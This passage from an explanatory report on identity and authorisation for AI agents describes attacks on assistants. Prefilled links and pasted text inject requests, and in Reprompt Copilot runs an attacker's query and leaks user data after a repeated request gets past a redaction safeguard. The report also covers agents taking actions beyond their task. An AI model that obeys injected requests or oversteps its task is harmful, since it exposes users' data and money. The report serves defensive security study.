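The set-up also made some failures more likely. OpenClaw's developers warn that its agents aren't meant for several users and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to an agent's channels. Shapira and colleagues ignored this advice and gave the agents unrestricted shells. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how a carefully configured agent would behave, but they are a useful warning for the web shop, because its support agent has to talk to strangers.

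### Requests that the user sent but didn't write

An agent can also know who its user is and still misjudge whose request it is carrying out. According to Microsoft, most major assistants accept web links that open a conversation with a prefilled request. The companies with "Summarize with AI" buttons used such links to plant advertising in assistants' memories.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), a security company's report on its own research, showed that a link of this kind could also steal data from Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. When the victim clicked the link, it opened Microsoft's real website, and Copilot immediately ran the attacker's request in the victim's logged-in session. A safeguard removed private information from outgoing web requests, but only on the first attempt, so a repeated request got through. The attacker's server then sent follow-up questions based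 on the earlier answers. The researchers obtained the user's name, location and a summary of the last conversation. The theft continued even if the victim closed the chat.

Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). Reprompt didn't affect the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but a later attack, SearchLeak, did. With SearchLeak, one click could expose an employee's emails, calendar and stored files, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too. The United Nations University (UNU) reports a third case, CoSnitch, in which researchers questioned Copilot about how it handled web addresses until it revealed an undocumented setting, then used that setting in a malicious link.

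Stronger login security wouldn't have stopped Reprompt, because the attacker's text was entered as the user's prompt in the victim's own session. The login identified the person who clicked, but it couldn't show that someone else had written the request.

Varonis advises developers to treat text from a link as untrusted, and users to read pre-filled requests before running them. Users can do this only if the assistant waits, which it could do by filling in the box and leaving the user to press "send". Even then, the user might not read a long request, and a misleading one might look harmless.

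Waiting for the user to press "send" doesn't help with pasted prompts, because the user does send them. Greshake and colleagues describe an attack in which a web page adds an instruction to whatever a visitor copies. A fraudster could also persuade someone to paste a block of text, for example by promising that it will fix a fault. The app could treat pasted text as a document whose instructions the agent shouldn't follow. But many people paste in useful prompts from their notes, and the agent would then ignore instructions they wanted it to follow.

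An attacker may also pose as the agent. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, an agent could use this feature to ask for passwords, though the protocol advises against it. Such requests are dangerous even when the agent is honest, because a user who often types passwords for an assistant has little reason to hesitate when an impostor asks.

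### What people approve

If neither the model nor the login can identify who made a request, the user's approval may be the last safeguard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people without a software background use that approval. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them.

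One group approved or refused every action. For another, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then decided the cases covered by "ask". The table gives the share of people who approved an excessive action when the agent asked them:

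| Action outside the task | Approved every action themselves | AI model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
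| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The harmless phone call inflates the totals. The three groups approved 32%, 40% and 61% of the other actions. These rates are still high for actions such as reading private messages, which nobody had asked the agent to do.

Writing rules in advance didn't help, mainly because people postponed the decision by setting 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". When actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically are included, 60% of excessive actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action themselves. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the participants. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

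The study had a single author and no ethics review. It also had no attacker, and participants risked none of their own money or data, so the percentages don't measure how often fraud would succeed. They do show that an accurate message isn't enough, because every participant saw a plain description of the action with the recipient, amount or data involved. People who approved every action spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each.

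*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found, through interviews and a survey, that even software practitioners watch an agent more or less closely depending partly on how much they trust it, how much time they have and how tired they are. An attacker can exploit that fatigue. NIST compares this tactic to a known attack on logins, in which a thief who has a password sends the owner repeated login requests until the owner approves one to make them stop.

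Anthropic's paid testers did even worse than Yan's participants. Neither experiment included a caller who could explain away each warning as it appeared, as the one who deceived Mara could.

### Signatures for people and agents

A digital signature would stop the fake colleague much more reliably than the agent's judgement. For a staff request, it could work as follows:

1. The colleague's device stores a private key, a secret number that never leaves it.
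2. When he sends the request, the device uses the key to compute a signature from the exact text.
3. The shop's software checks the signature with a matching public key, which the shop recorded when it hired him.
4. If the signature is valid, the software attaches his verified name to the message. An authorisation check then decides whether he may request the change.

A display name has no effect on this process, and changing one character of the message invalidates the signature. To get a valid signature, the impostor would have to steal the device or trick the colleague into signing.

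Signatures can't detect that kind of trick. If the colleague copies an attacker's text into his message, he signs that text along with the rest. When Mara asks for the "protected" address, her session is genuine and her signature would be too. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of iProov, describes the same gap for agents. An agent may present a valid login, he says, even though nobody has verified that the user intended the particular action. His company sells identity checks, but Reprompt showed that the problem is real.

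Agents also need their own identities. Many people give an agent their password, so a bank can't tell whether the customer or the agent made a payment. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person it works for. The bank could then let Mara's agent view her balance but require Mara herself to approve a transfer to someone new.

Agents often carry bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a leaked token until it expires. A safer token works only if the program presenting it can also prove that it holds a particular key. NIST recommends this method, along with tokens that expire quickly and give only the access the current task needs.

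These measures identify an agent to the services it uses. The shop also has to identify the people who talk to its agent. Even a perfect credential would prove only that the request to change Mara's address came from the support agent. It would not show whether a stranger had talked the agent into making the request. The credential protects Mara only if the software also passes on the verified identity of the person behind each request.

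### Independent channels and trustworthy messages

An out-of-band check needs a channel the attacker doesn't control and contact details the shop had before the request. The agents in SEA made few of the checks available to them, and in its hardest tasks accomplices answered the calls. The two agents that asked Andy on Discord did so through the account in question.

A second channel also adds little if someone can take it over through the first. Suppose thieves control the email accounts of 2% of the shop's customers and, independently, the phones of 2%. They control both for only 0.04% of customers, so requiring both would protect almost all the customers whose email or phone has been taken over. But if customers can change their phone number with a link sent by email, anyone who controls the email account can pass both checks, and the figure returns to 2%. The shop should therefore wait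 some time before relying on a new phone number, though this again inconveniences honest customers who have lost access to both channels.

Confirmations have similar weaknesses, even when software writes them from the tool call, because translating the call into plain language is difficult. Yan had an AI model sort tools into categories such as "delete" and "spend" by reading their developers' descriptions. In simulations where the user had banned a category, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it. Yan tested only honest descriptions, but an attacker who supplies a tool could write a misleading one. For a few dangerous tools, a developer can avoid these problems by writing and testing each confirmation by hand.

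*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A confirmation message could show both. The employee who requested a summary would see "You asked for a summary. This action would change a customer's recovery address." That is harder to approve out of habit than a message showing only the new address. It would help Mara less, because she did ask for the change.

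People could also give each question more attention if they were asked fewer. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves a planned set of actions once. This may not work well, though, because people in Yan's study who tried to decide in advance mostly put the decision off. The shop could decide for them by refusing certain actions outright and asking only about those that are both unusual and hard to reverse.

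### NIST's work on agent identity

Companies can't build all of this alone, because an agent may have to prove its identity to services run by many other companies. In February 2026, NIST began work on a shared approach by asking for comments on a planned demonstration project (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It asked how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, how to link its actions to a human's approval, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. It also proposed tracking where prompts and data come from.

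The paper builds on existing standards. OAuth lets one service grant another limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives running programs identities that other programs can verify. Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside companies, leaving out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the ones a fraudster would use.

NIST received more than 600 responses and has since decided to cover consumer uses as well. These are harder because, as NIST points out in its August post, a business has little control over the agents its customers bring and may not be able to tell them from people. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidance on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

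NIST then published ten principles on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that expires and can be withdrawn by the owner. The principles also call for separating an agent's permissions from its decisions, involving humans when the stakes are higher, and keeping a record that the agent can't alter. NIST says preventing a confused deputy requires several of these measures together.

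NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a listing for a talk on 10 November, still calls the demonstration project "planned", and the practice guide meant to show companies how to build such a system is yet to come. So NIST has described what good identity systems should do, but it hasn't yet shown that they stop impostors.

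### Testing whether identity checks work

A useful test would measure how often a check accepts impostors and how often it rejects real customers. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 recovery requests a month, 20 of them from impostors, and a new check stops 95% of impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of real customers. Each month it would stop 19 takeovers and turn away about 200 real customers. Whether that is a good result depends on how quickly the shop can help those 200 by another route, and on whether impostors can use that route too.

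To test agents, researchers could send the same request from the owner, from a stranger using the owner's display name, and from a thief using the owner's real account, each in both a familiar channel and a new one. They could also test a request from an honest owner who has lost every account. The attackers should have time to adapt, because the new-channel trick took a long time to find. If 300 independent impostors all failed, researchers could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 1%.

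Testing users requires deceiving them, so it also needs ethical review, simulated money and a full explanation afterwards. Participants would handle ordinary tasks until they were used to the agent, and some would then receive a call from an actor urging them to approve a transfer. Researchers would compare an ordinary confirmation with one written by software, a delay, and a call to a second person, to see which still work when someone is coaching the user.
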